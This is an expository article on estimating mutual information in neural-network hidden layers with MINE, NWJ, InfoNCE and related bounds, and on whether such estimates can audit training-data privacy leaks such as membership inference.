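# Variational mutual-information estimates of hidden layers, and whether they can audit training-data privacy

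## Mutual information, hidden layers and two kinds of privacy leak

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Machine-learning researchers use it to measure how much information about an input, such as a photograph, remains in each hidden layer of a neural network. They can rarely calculate it exactly, so they often train a second, smaller network to estimate it from samples. The best-known methods, MINE (mutual information neural estimator) and InfoNCE, are variational lower bounds, meaning that they maximize an expression that, on average, is no greater than the true mutual information.

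When a company trains a network on medical records or private messages, the network sometimes retains individual records, and people with access to it can sometimes extract them. The company could estimate how much information the network carries before releasing it, but whether that helps depends on what the information is about, and two quite different kinds of leak often share the same name.

### Entropy and mutual information

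Toss a fair coin and call the result X. Entropy measures the uncertainty about X before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p(x) is the probability of outcome x. For the coin, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits, and the same coin has exactly one bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A secret with M equally likely values has entropy ln M, so a random four-digit PIN has ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

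Now send the result of the toss down a noisy line that flips it one time in ten, and call what arrives T. Someone who receives heads should be 90% confident that the coin landed heads. The uncertainty that remains, written H(X|T), is the entropy of a 90/10 coin, which is 0.325 nats. Mutual information is the part that T removed:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats

A line that flipped half of all tosses would carry no information, and a perfect line would carry all 0.693 nats. Mutual information is symmetric, so T provides exactly as much information about X as X provides about T.

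There is another way to arrive at the same number, and the estimators depend on it. Write down many pairs (x, t) from the noisy line. Then make a second list by shuffling the t's, so that each x sits beside a t from some other toss. In the true pairs the two entries agree 90% of the time, and in the mismatched pairs they agree half the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two such distributions are. For distributions P and Q it is the average of ln(P/Q) over draws from P, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the true pairs from the mismatched ones. For the noisy line, each of the two agreeing pairs has probability 0.45 in the true list and 0.25 in the shuffled one, while each disagreeing pair has 0.05 against 0.25:

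0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

So the better one can tell true pairs from shuffled pairs, the more information the two variables share.

Coins are a poor model of pixels and activations, which take continuous values. The standard continuous example is a pair of Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with correlation ρ, for which

I(X;T) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats of mutual information. Adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian signal produces this correlation when the noise has slightly less than a quarter of the signal's variance. Mutual information rises slowly at first as ρ increases, then grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. It adds across independent pairs of coordinates, so two vectors with 20 such pairs share 16.6 nats, or 24 bits, enough to single out one item among about 16 million. The layers of real networks have hundreds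 or thousands of coordinates, far more than the 20 in this example.

### From information to guesses

Suppose someone wants to recover X and has only T to go on. They can run any program on T, for as long as they like, to produce a guess X̂. The data processing inequality is the theorem that this cannot create information:

I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;T)

The condition is that the guess depends on X only through T. If an attacker also has outside knowledge, any calculation of the leak has to start from what they already knew. If they already have the secret, protecting T makes no difference.

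Fano's inequality turns nats into a chance of guessing wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the common form for a secret with M equally likely values:

P(wrong guess) ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln M

Here I is the mutual information between the secret and the guess. By the data processing inequality, it is at most the information about the secret in whatever the guesser saw. The denominator is the initial uncertainty about the secret, so a guesser needs nearly that much information to be right almost always. For the PIN, the initial uncertainty is 9.2 nats. If a thief's evidence carries 1 nat about the PIN, the thief will be wrong at least 81% of the time. With 5 nats, the minimum error rate is about 38%.

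The inequality follows from splitting the uncertainty that remains after a guess into two parts. The first is whether the guess was right, a yes-or-no question that contributes at most ln 2. The second, which arises only if the guess was wrong, is which of the other M − 1 values is correct. Adding the maximum for each part gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, and rearranging gives a lower bound on the error probability.

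The common form is useless for a yes-or-no secret because its right-hand side is never above zero. For that case, Scarlett and Cevher recommend the sharper version, I ≥ ln 2 − H₂(e), where e is the error rate and H₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For the noisy line's 0.368 nats, this gives an error rate of at least 10%, which is the rate a receiver gets by accepting whatever arrives.

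Fano's inequality guarantees that guessers do badly when they have little information, but not that they do well when they have plenty. For example, an encrypted message and its public key together determine the original text completely, but nobody can feasibly read it without the private key.

### Hidden layers

A trained neural network is a function whose internal numbers, the weights, were set by training. It processes its input in stages called layers. A network that reads chest X-rays might take in a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, about 50,000 numbers, and pass them through a few dozen layers. Each layer typically computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer produces the output, perhaps a probability of pneumonia. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers, and the vector of numbers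 that a hidden layer produces for one input is its activation.

For any chosen hidden layer, let f be the part of the network up to and including it. Then

T = f(X)

where X is the input and T the activation. Once training is over f stays put, so all the chance in this setup comes from X, that is, from which patient happens to walk in. The data processing inequality applies within the network too. A later layer that computes only on an earlier one cannot hold more information about the scan than the earlier one did.

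### Input leakage and training-data leakage

In split inference, a clinic might run the first few layers of the X-ray network on its own computer and send the activations, T, to a rented server, which runs the rest. The company that owns the server never receives the scan, but its staff might try to reconstruct it from T. How much they could recover is a question of input leakage, measured by I(X;T). *Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), a review of how trained models leak data, classes this kind of access as grey-box, meaning that the attacker sees the output of intermediate layers without necessarily knowing the weights. The person at risk is the patient whose scan the network is processing, whose data may not have been used in training.

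If the hospital that trained the network publishes it, anyone can download the weights, W, and try to work out whose scans were in the training set, S. This is training-data leakage. Here the training set varies: the hospital could have drawn a different group of patients and trained the network afresh, and I(S;W) measures how much the finished weights reveal about which group it drew. The patients in that group are at risk, even if they were last scanned years ago. I(S;W) also limits what an attacker without the weights can learn about S by querying the model, because the answers are computed from W. Jegorova and colleagues give the example of an image generator trained on X-rays with handwritten notes or recognisable implants. Such a generator might occasionally produce a near copy of a real patient's image.

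Neither quantity can be zero in a useful network. The server could not finish the diagnosis if the activations carried no information about the scan, and training would have achieved nothing if the weights carried no information about the training set.

The two leaks are easy to confuse because both are measured in nats and both can be described as "information in the network". *An Extension of Fano's Inequality* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Dalenius desideratum, an old ideal from the statistics of confidential data, as a privacy standard for training data. But its wording of the standard requires that a model reveal nothing new about the input to which someone applies it, which limits input leakage. The two leaks can differ, so a figure for one is not evidence about the other without a separate argument.

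### Terms for training-data privacy

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in the training set. This can be damaging even when the attacker learns nothing else. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a cancer study, where taking part reveals the diagnosis. The attacks mostly exploit models' tendency to do better on records they trained on.

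Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training records beyond the general pattern they share with others. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the subject, adopt Vitaly Feldman's definition, which compares a model's average performance on a record over many training runs that include it and many that don't. If a network gives a mislabelled scan its wrong label only when that scan was in the training set, it has memorised the scan. Usynin and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, a decline in performance on new data as training goes on. Memorising rare cases can improve a model's performance on other rare cases.

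Extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers the content of a training record. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this data reconstruction and reserves "model extraction" for theft of the model itself.

Differential privacy is a mathematical promise about a training procedure. Take any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results. A procedure A has ε-differential privacy if

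P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O]

so that adding or removing one person changes the odds of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that is about 11%, and at ε = 1 it is a factor of 2.7. Common variants allow a small probability δ that the promise fails. In practice people often choose much larger values, because a small ε costs accuracy. NIST notes that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, and e^19.61 is around 330 million. Read literally, that promise rules out very little. The real protection may be far better, since the theory often covers a worst case that seldom occurs, but the value of ε alone does not show how much better.

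A privacy audit measures how much a model or training procedure actually leaks about its training records. Auditors usually attack the model themselves. Many randomly insert records called canaries into the training data, then check whether the model reveals them.

### Why a mutual-information audit appeals

An attack that recovers a training record shows that the model leaks, but a failed attack does not rule out a leak, because a better attack might succeed. Attacks can therefore put a lower bound on the size of a leak, but not an upper bound.

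The true mutual information would supply the missing upper limit on attacks. Attackers can infer things about the training set only from what they see, so by the data processing inequality I(S;W) limits all of them, including those with unlimited computing power and those using methods not yet invented. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) makes this limit exact. Let q₀ be the best success rate an attacker could reach by guessing before a release, and q the rate after seeing it. The paper proves that the KL divergence between a coin with bias q and a coin with bias q₀ is at most the mutual information between the data and the release. The theorem covers any goal the attacker might have, and the release can be a trained model. In the paper's example, an attacker must identify a record among 100 equally likely candidates, a 1% chance by guessing. If the release carries 1 nat about the data,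 no attacker can succeed more than 36% of the time.

The same bound covers membership inference. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a database system that adds noise to its answers to stay within a budget of mutual information. With a budget of a quarter of a nat, an attacker who starts from even odds on whether a person's record is included can be right at most about 84% of the time. An audit would therefore need to find much less mutual information than that to be reassuring.

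*Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) contains a related result for an attacker who must pick out a model's training records from a pool of candidates. Again, the information in the weights about which candidates were used for training limits how well any such attacker can do.

Jha and colleagues extend the idea to hidden layers. They propose the mutual information between a network's inputs and its activations or outputs as a measure of how vulnerable the network is to any kind of membership inference. Activations are easy to collect, because one can run the finished network on thousands of inputs in minutes, whereas each new sample of S and W requires a complete training run. But the guarantees apply to the true mutual information, which researchers have to estimate from samples for a real network.

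## How MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE estimate mutual information

For a coin, one can list every outcome and add up the terms. This doesn't work for chest X-rays and their activations, because no two scans are alike and nearly every value of T occurs only once. Sorting the values into bins helps only when there are few dimensions. With ten bins per coordinate, 20 coordinates make 10²⁰ cells, far more than any dataset could fill. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that older methods, which rely on bins or on distances between neighbouring points, often break down beyond about ten dimensions.

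MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE estimate mutual information without estimating the underlying probabilities. They train a neural network to tell true pairs (x, t) from shuffled ones, then convert how well it does so into an estimate in nats.

### The density ratio

The quantity behind all three methods is the density ratio:

r(x,t) = p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))

It is the number of times more often a pair occurs among true pairs than among shuffled ones. For the noisy line, it was 1.8 when the two entries agreed and 0.2 when they did not. Mutual information is the average of its logarithm over true pairs:

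I(X;T) = E_true[ln r(x,t)]

E_true stands for an average over true pairs, and E_shuf will stand for an average over shuffled ones.

The rest of this section uses one example. Let X be one of 256 equally likely symbols, such as a random byte, and let T be an exact copy of it. The entropy of X is ln 256 = 5.55 nats, or 8 bits, and knowing T removes all of it, so the mutual information is 5.55 nats. The two symbols are always equal in a true pair, but only one time in 256 in a shuffled pair. The density ratio is therefore 256 when the symbols are equal and 0 otherwise, and the average of its logarithm over true pairs is ln 256, which equals the mutual information.

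A network can learn this ratio by learning to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. It sees an equal mix of both and estimates the probability that each pair is true. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) show in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* that if these probabilities are exactly right, the logarithm of the odds is ln r(x,t). This follows from Bayes' rule, because when both kinds are equally common, the odds that a pair is true equal its probability among true pairs divided by its probability among shuffled pairs. For a pair of equal symbols, the odds are 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, and the log odds are 5.55.

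Researchers call such a network a critic. I(X;T) is the average of a perfect critic's scores over true pairs, and the plug-in estimate is the same average for a trained critic. Real critics are imperfect, and nothing stops this average from being too high. In the example, a critic that scores equal symbols at 10 and different symbols at 0 separates the pairs well enough, but the plug-in estimate is 10 nats, nearly twice the true value. A variational lower bound adds a term that penalises inflated scores, so a bad critic can only make the result too low when the averages are exact.

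### Barber–Agakov: a decoder that predicts x from t

The simplest lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003, uses a decoder instead of a critic. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive the other bounds from it. Since p(x,t) = p(x|t) p(t), the density ratio is also p(x|t)/p(x), and

I(X;T) = E_true[ln p(x|t)/p(x)]

Nobody knows p(x|t), the true distribution of inputs behind a given activation. So train a decoder q(x|t) that makes its best guess, and write the logarithm as a sum:

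ln p(x|t)/p(x) = ln q(x|t)/p(x) + ln p(x|t)/q(x|t)

Averaged over true pairs, the last term is a KL divergence between the true distribution and the decoder's guess, which is never negative. Dropping it can only lower the total, so

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E_true[ln q(x|t)]

The bound is tight only when the decoder is the true p(x|t). For any other decoder, the gap equals the KL divergence dropped in the derivation.

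In the copy example, a decoder that always assigns probability 1 to the correct symbol gives 5.55 + ln 1 = 5.55 nats. A decoder that ignores t and assigns equal probability to all 256 symbols gives 5.55 − 5.55 = 0 nats. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the correct symbol gives 5.44 nats.

The formula contains H(X), which is ln 256 here but unknown for chest X-rays. It also requires a decoder that can assign a probability to every possible scan. Poole and colleagues point out that two layers can still be compared without knowing H(X), because it is the same for both and cancels in the difference. But the accuracy of that comparison depends on how good both decoders are.

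Barber and Agakov also gave an upper bound. It requires a guess q(t) at the overall distribution of T:

I(X;T) ≤ average over x of KL(p(t|x) ‖ q(t))

With q(t) uniform over the 256 symbols, this gives 5.55 nats. If q(t) puts half its weight on one symbol and spreads the rest evenly over the others, it gives 6.21. The calculation requires knowing p(t|x), the distribution of T for a given input, which is known when someone deliberately adds noise of a known kind to a layer.

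### Donsker–Varadhan

To get rid of H(X), Poole and colleagues build the decoder out of the data distribution itself. Take any critic c(x,t) and use it to reweight p(x):

q(x|t) = p(x) e^{c(x,t)} / Z(t)

Z(t) is the average of e^{c(x,t)} over inputs x drawn without regard to t. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This decoder starts from the ordinary spread of inputs and shifts weight towards those that the critic scores highly for this t. When it goes into the Barber–Agakov bound, p(x) cancels and so does the entropy:

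I(X;T) ≥ E_true[c(x,t)] − average over t of ln Z(t)

Only scores are left, and one can compute them from samples. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so replacing the last term with the logarithm of the average of Z(t) can only lower the bound. The average of Z(t) over t is just the average of e^c over shuffled pairs, which gives

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[c] − ln E_shuf[e^c]

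This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved for KL divergences in general. MINE maximises it.

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) gives a short, direct proof that also shows the size of the gap between the bound and the true mutual information. Reweighting the shuffled pairs by e^c and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives G, the distribution of pairs that the critic implies. The gap is KL(true pairs ‖ G). It is zero when G matches the true pairs, which happens when the critic is ln r(x,t) plus any constant. The constant makes no difference because adding 5 to every score raises both terms of the bound by 5.

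In the copy example, the ideal critic gives equal symbols a score of ln 256 and different symbols a score of minus infinity (in practice, a very negative number). Its average score over true pairs is 5.55. Among shuffled pairs, e^c is 256 one time in 256 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1, and ln 1 = 0. The bound is therefore 5.55 nats, the full mutual information. A critic that gives every pair the same score, whatever that score is, gets a bound of 0. The critic that scores equal symbols at 10 and different symbols at 0, which gave a misleading plug-in estimate, gets 5.53 because the second term subtracts almost 4.5 nats from its average score of 10.

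### NWJ

The Donsker–Varadhan bound subtracts the logarithm of an average. When that average is estimated from a small sample, its logarithm is too low on average. The estimated bound is therefore too high on average and may exceed the true mutual information, even though the exact bound never does.

XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan published a bound in 2010 without this problem. The logarithm curve lies below each of its tangent lines. The tangent at z = e is the line z/e, so ln z ≤ z/e for every positive z. Applying this to the second term gives

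I(X;T) ≥ E_true[c] − E_shuf[e^c] / e

Both terms are now plain averages, so for any fixed critic, fresh samples give unbiased estimates of them and unbiased gradients for training the critic.

The drawback of NWJ is that, for the same critic, its bound is never higher than Donsker–Varadhan and usually lower. If z is the average of e^c over shuffled pairs, z/e is above ln z except at z = e, where the two bounds agree. NWJ reaches the true mutual information only for the critic 1 + ln r(x,t), whereas the Donsker–Varadhan critic can be off by a constant. In the copy example, the NWJ critic must score equal symbols at 6.55, which gives 6.55 − 1 = 5.55 nats. With the ideal Donsker–Varadhan critic, which scores them at 5.55, NWJ gives 5.18. For a critic that gives every pair the same score, NWJ gives at most 0, which it reaches only when that score is 1.

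### InfoNCE: picking the partner out of K

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) as a way to learn useful features from unlabelled data. In their speech experiment, one network compressed each 10 milliseconds of a recording into a vector, and another summarised the recording so far. The networks were trained to pick the vector for a moment slightly later in the same recording from a set that also contained vectors from elsewhere. A simple classifier could then use the summaries to identify which of 251 speakers was talking with 97.4% accuracy, though the networks had been trained without speaker labels.

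The same multiple-choice task measures mutual information. Take an activation t and K inputs, x₁ to x_K. One is the input that produced t, and the others are random. The critic scores each input against t, and the scores become probabilities:

P(xᵢ is the partner) = e^{c(xᵢ,t)} / Σⱼ e^{c(xⱼ,t)}

Let L be the average of −ln P for the true partner. This is the usual loss for a classifier with K classes. The InfoNCE bound is

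I(X;T) ≥ ln K − L

The bound can be read as a reduction in uncertainty about the true partner's position. Without t, all K positions are equally likely, so the entropy is ln K nats. If the critic scores all K candidates equally, L is ln K and the bound is 0. If it always gives the true partner probability 1, L is 0 and the bound is ln K.

Van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation in their derivation, which Poole and colleagues showed to be unnecessary. Their proof starts from NWJ. Suppose x₁ is the true partner. The other K − 1 inputs have nothing to do with t, so all K together carry exactly as much information about t as x₁ does alone, and NWJ applies to the whole set. Let m be the average of e^{c(xⱼ,t)} over the K inputs, and use the critic

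1 + ln(e^{c(x₁,t)} / m)

Over true sets, the average score is 1 plus the average of ln(e^{c(x₁,t)}/m). The term that NWJ subtracts is the average of e^{c(x₁,t)}/m over sets in which t is unrelated to all K inputs. In those sets there is nothing special about x₁, so each of the K inputs would give the same average. Together they average to m/m = 1. The two 1s cancel, and what remains is

I(X;T) ≥ E[ln(e^{c(x₁,t)} / m)]

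which is another way of writing ln K − L.

This form also shows why InfoNCE can't exceed ln K. The average m includes the true partner's term, divided by K, so the fraction can never be more than K. If m covered only the other K − 1 inputs, the estimate would have no ceiling, but it would no longer be a lower bound.

With K = 32, the limit is ln 32 = 3.47 nats, so InfoNCE cannot reach the true 5.55 in the copy example with any critic. Even the ideal critic averages only 3.38, because in about 11% of sets at least one of the 31 random symbols equals t by chance, and the critic must then divide its probability among the matching symbols. Raising K to 256 makes the limit equal to the true value, but each set then contains an average of about one random symbol that equals t, and the ideal critic averages 4.97. With K = 4,096, it averages 5.51.

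The best InfoNCE critic is ln r(x,t) plus any function of t. Adding 100 to every score for one particular t doesn't change the estimate, because InfoNCE only compares the scores of the K inputs for the same t. This makes the critic easier to train but rules out the plug-in estimate, since the critic's average score can be anything. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE should not count as an estimate of mutual information. As the critic improves, InfoNCE approaches a different measure of how far apart true and shuffled pairs are, and for any finite K this measure is smaller than the mutual information unless both are zero. That is a fair objection to reporting an InfoNCE figure as the information in a layer, but the figure is still a valid lower bound.

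The table gives the results for five critics in the copy example, in nats, using exact averages.

| Score for equal / different symbols | Plug-in | Donsker–Varadhan | NWJ | InfoNCE, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 3 / 0 | 3 | 2.93 | 2.60 | 2.49 |
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 5.53 | −22.02 | 3.38 |
| 5.55 / −∞ | 5.55 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 3.38 |
| 6.55 / −∞ | 6.55 | 5.55 | 5.55 | 3.38 |

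The −22.02 is still a correct lower bound, but a useless one, and training would quickly move the critic away from those scores. The 3 / 0 critic is more worrying in practice, because all three bounds give believable values that are well below the true mutual information.

### The MINE algorithm

Belghazi and colleagues train the critic with the Donsker–Varadhan bound as its objective. For a hidden layer, the procedure is:

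1. Draw a batch of b inputs and run the network on them to get b true pairs.
2. Shuffle the activations within the batch, so that each input sits beside an activation from another one.
3. Run the critic on the true and the shuffled pairs, and compute V = mean of c over the true pairs − ln(mean of e^c over the shuffled pairs).
4. Change the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises V.
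5. Repeat with new batches until V stops rising.

Step 4 needs a correction. The gradient of V is

mean of ∇c − (mean of e^c ∇c) / (mean of e^c)

where the first mean is over true pairs and the other two are over shuffled pairs. Each mean is right on average, but a ratio of two small-sample means is not. The copy example shows how far off it can be. If one draws 32 shuffled pairs independently, there is an 88% chance that none of them has equal symbols, and then the denominator leaves out the only pairs that a good critic scores highly. Belghazi and colleagues replace the denominator with an exponential moving average, a running mean over many batches that gives the latest ones the most weight. They report that this improved MINE's performance throughout their experiments.

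They offered the correction as a practical fix, and Poole and colleagues later found a justification. The tangent-line step in NWJ works at any positive point a, not only at e, and gives

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[c] − E_shuf[e^c]/a − ln a + 1

Setting a = e gives NWJ, and setting a to the moving average gives exactly the corrected MINE gradient. MINE's training steps therefore follow the gradient of a lower bound, but its reported estimate, the Donsker–Varadhan expression computed on a batch, is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Poole and colleagues suggest reporting the bound that contains a instead. A slightly wrong a lowers this bound only a little. For the 10 / 0 critic, the best a is about 87 and gives 5.53 nats, while a = 50 gives 5.35.

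Belghazi and colleagues also prove that MINE converges on the true mutual information given a large enough critic and enough samples. In practice, though, it needs a very large number of samples when the mutual information is high.

The published MINE algorithm ends when training ends, so an auditor has to add a separate evaluation, because the critic can memorise the training pairs. Suppose X and T are unrelated and the auditor has 1,000 pairs. A large critic can give high scores to those pairs and very low scores to the other 999,000 combinations of the same inputs and activations. The objective on the training data then approaches ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, although the true mutual information is 0. To avoid this, the auditor can set some pairs aside at the start, freeze the critic after training and compute the bound on the held-out pairs. Memorising the training pairs doesn't help the critic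 score these, so the false 6.9 nats disappear.

Published tests often miss this failure. Abdelaleem and colleagues observe that researchers commonly test estimators on synthetic data and draw a fresh batch at every training step, so the critic never sees the same pair twice and has nothing to memorise. A hospital with a fixed collection of scans has to reuse the same pairs, which the critic can memorise. Abdelaleem and colleagues add a rule for stopping training early, check whether the estimate drifts as the amount of data changes, and report a confidence interval.

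### Joint and separable critics

The critic can have either of two common designs. A joint critic takes x and t together as one long input and returns a score. MINE uses this design. A separable critic has two networks, one of which turns x into a short vector g(x) while the other turns t into a vector h(t) of the same length. The score is their dot product:

c(x,t) = g(x) · h(t)

The original InfoNCE critic is of this kind, with a matrix of learned weights between the two vectors.

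Joint and separable critics differ mainly in how much computation they need. InfoNCE usually takes its mismatched pairs from the same batch, so it must score every input against every activation. For a batch of N, a joint critic needs N² passes through the network, while a separable critic needs N passes through each of its two networks, followed by dot products that take little computation. With a batch of 4,096, that is about 16.8 million passes for a joint critic and 8,192 for a separable one. Since InfoNCE needs big batches to raise the ceiling on its estimates, it nearly always uses a separable critic. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) uses a separable critic for a physics problem for the same reason. Its critic is small, with 32 units in each of two layers and output vectors of eight numbers. MINE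 can use a joint critic with only 2N passes because it scores just the batch's true pairs and one shuffled copy of them.

A separable critic is also more limited, because the dot product of two vectors of length d can produce only score tables of rank d or less. In the copy example, the table with 10 for equal symbols and 0 for all others has rank 256, so a separable critic needs vectors of length 256 to reproduce it exactly. With shorter vectors it can still score the right symbol highest, but the scores for the wrong symbols will be uneven. Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that the length of the vectors has to suit the number of independent factors that X and T share. When that number is small, short vectors suffice even if X has thousands of coordinates.

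Critic designs are paired with particular bounds only by habit, and Abdelaleem and colleagues note that any critic can go with any bound. They write both designs as a single formula, in which g and h transform x and t and a final function combines the results. Poole and colleagues found that joint critics generally did better with NWJ, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice. It therefore makes sense to use a joint critic when compute allows, and to try more than one design. Each design gives a lower bound, so, apart from sampling error, the highest held-out estimate is the closest to the true mutual information.

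### Refinements that keep the lower bound

Later work has mostly tried to get past the ln K ceiling without the instability of Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ. Poole and colleagues blend InfoNCE with NWJ. They replace the batch average m in InfoNCE's denominator with a weighted average of m (weight α) and a separately learned function of t (weight 1 − α). Setting α = 1 gives InfoNCE, and α = 0 gives NWJ. Values in between still give a lower bound, with a ceiling of ln(K/α). With K = 32 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 8.07 nats, which is enough for the copy example, but the estimates become noisier as α falls.

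Ryu and colleagues found a similar family that runs from Donsker–Varadhan to NWJ. For any critic and any β ≥ 0,

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[c] − (β + 1) ln( (β + E_shuf[e^c]) / (β + 1) )

At β = 0 this is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. As β grows, the bound falls steadily towards a version of NWJ whose best critic is ln r instead of 1 + ln r. The 10 / 0 critic gives 5.53 nats at β = 0 and 2.43 at β = 1. Because Donsker–Varadhan is the tightest bound in the family for a given critic, the family is mainly useful for understanding how the two bounds relate.

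Dorent and colleagues take a different route and return to the classifier that sorts true pairs from shuffled ones. Its loss is much more stable than an average of exponentials, and until their paper there was no general formula for turning it into a lower bound on mutual information. They get one in two steps, by way of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their even mixture M:

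JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Unlike the KL divergence, it can never be more than ln 2.

The first step connects it to the classifier. Knowing whether a pair is true or shuffled is worth ln 2 nats when both are equally likely, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much of that one can learn by looking at the pair. A classifier can do no better than this, so if its average loss is L_CE, then

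JS(true pairs, shuffled pairs) ≥ ln 2 − L_CE

The second step asks how small the KL divergence can be for a given Jensen–Shannon divergence. A theorem by Peter Harremoës and Igor Vajda reduces this to distributions with only two outcomes, and Dorent and colleagues show that the smallest value occurs when one of the outcomes is certain under P. If y is the KL divergence in that case, the corresponding Jensen–Shannon divergence is

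JS = ln 2 − ½ [ (1 + e^{−y}) ln(1 + e^{−y}) + y e^{−y} ]

Setting the left side to ln 2 − L_CE and solving numerically for y gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Training does not need this step, because a lower loss always gives a higher bound.

In the copy example, the bound is exact. The symbols always match in a true pair and match with probability 1/256 in a shuffled one, which is the worst case in the theorem. The best possible classifier has a loss of 0.0128, which gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.6804 and a bound of 5.55 nats. A classifier with a loss of 0.02 gives a bound of 5.01 nats, so an error of 0.007 in the loss lowers the bound by about half a nat. As the information grows, the Jensen–Shannon divergence approaches ln 2, and small errors in the loss change the bound more. These errors matter much less below a few nats. In tests on data with known mutual information,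 Dorent and colleagues found the bound steadier than MINE and NWJ.

Abdelaleem and colleagues instead restrain the critic. They make the vectors g(x) and h(t) random and add a penalty that keeps them close to a standard Gaussian distribution, so the critic cannot give each training pair its own sharply defined place. They then apply any of the bounds to the vectors. By the data processing inequality, the vectors cannot share more information than X and T do, so the result is still a lower bound on I(X;T).

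Some popular estimators give up the lower-bound guarantee to gain accuracy. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, limit how large or small e^c can be in the second term of Donsker–Varadhan, which makes the estimate much steadier. Their method, SMILE, can exceed the true value even with a perfect critic. In the copy example, if the scores in that term are held between −5 and 5, the ideal critic gives 6.08 nats instead of the true 5.55. Ryu and colleagues add an option to the InfoNCE task, "none of these inputs is the partner". This fixes the overall level of the scores, so the critic learns the density ratio itself, which makes the plug-in estimate possible. That estimate came closest to the true value in their tests, which covered 2 to 10 bits of information. The true value is unknown for a real hidden layer, so an auditor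 who uses either method cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

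## Why a hidden layer needs noise or rounding before it can be measured

The estimators described so far need a finite quantity to estimate, and an ordinary hidden layer usually has no useful one. A trained network is a fixed function. If it gives every input a different activation, anyone who knew the exact activation could in principle recover the input, so the layer holds all the information in the input regardless of what the network has learned.

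### Four inputs and one neuron

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, train a single neuron that takes a number x and outputs tanh(wx + b), where tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Training sets the weight w and the bias b. The input is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the neuron has to separate 3 from the others. If the four inputs are equally likely, their entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

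The table gives the mutual information between input and output, in nats, as the weight grows. The bias stays at −2.3w, which is roughly the ratio that training produced.

| Weight | Exact output | Output as a 32-bit number | Output plus noise of 0.01 | Output sorted into 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

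The exact output carries 1.39 nats at every weight except zero, because tanh always rises and so never gives two inputs the same value. At a weight of 5, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 all lie within 0.000005 of −1. A computer that stores 32-bit numbers rounds the first two to the same value. The bins hide the differences among all three, as does noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The remaining 0.56 nats is the entropy of the label the neuron was trained to predict.

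For a discrete input X and a fixed function, X determines the layer's output T, so I(X;T) = H(T). If the function is one-to-one, H(T) = H(X), which equals ln N when an auditor treats a dataset of N different scans as the whole population, each equally likely. With 10,000 scans, I(X;T) is then 9.21 nats for every layer, before and after training. Goldfeld and colleagues note that this holds for strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, even when later layers have fewer neurons, except for a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of choosing.

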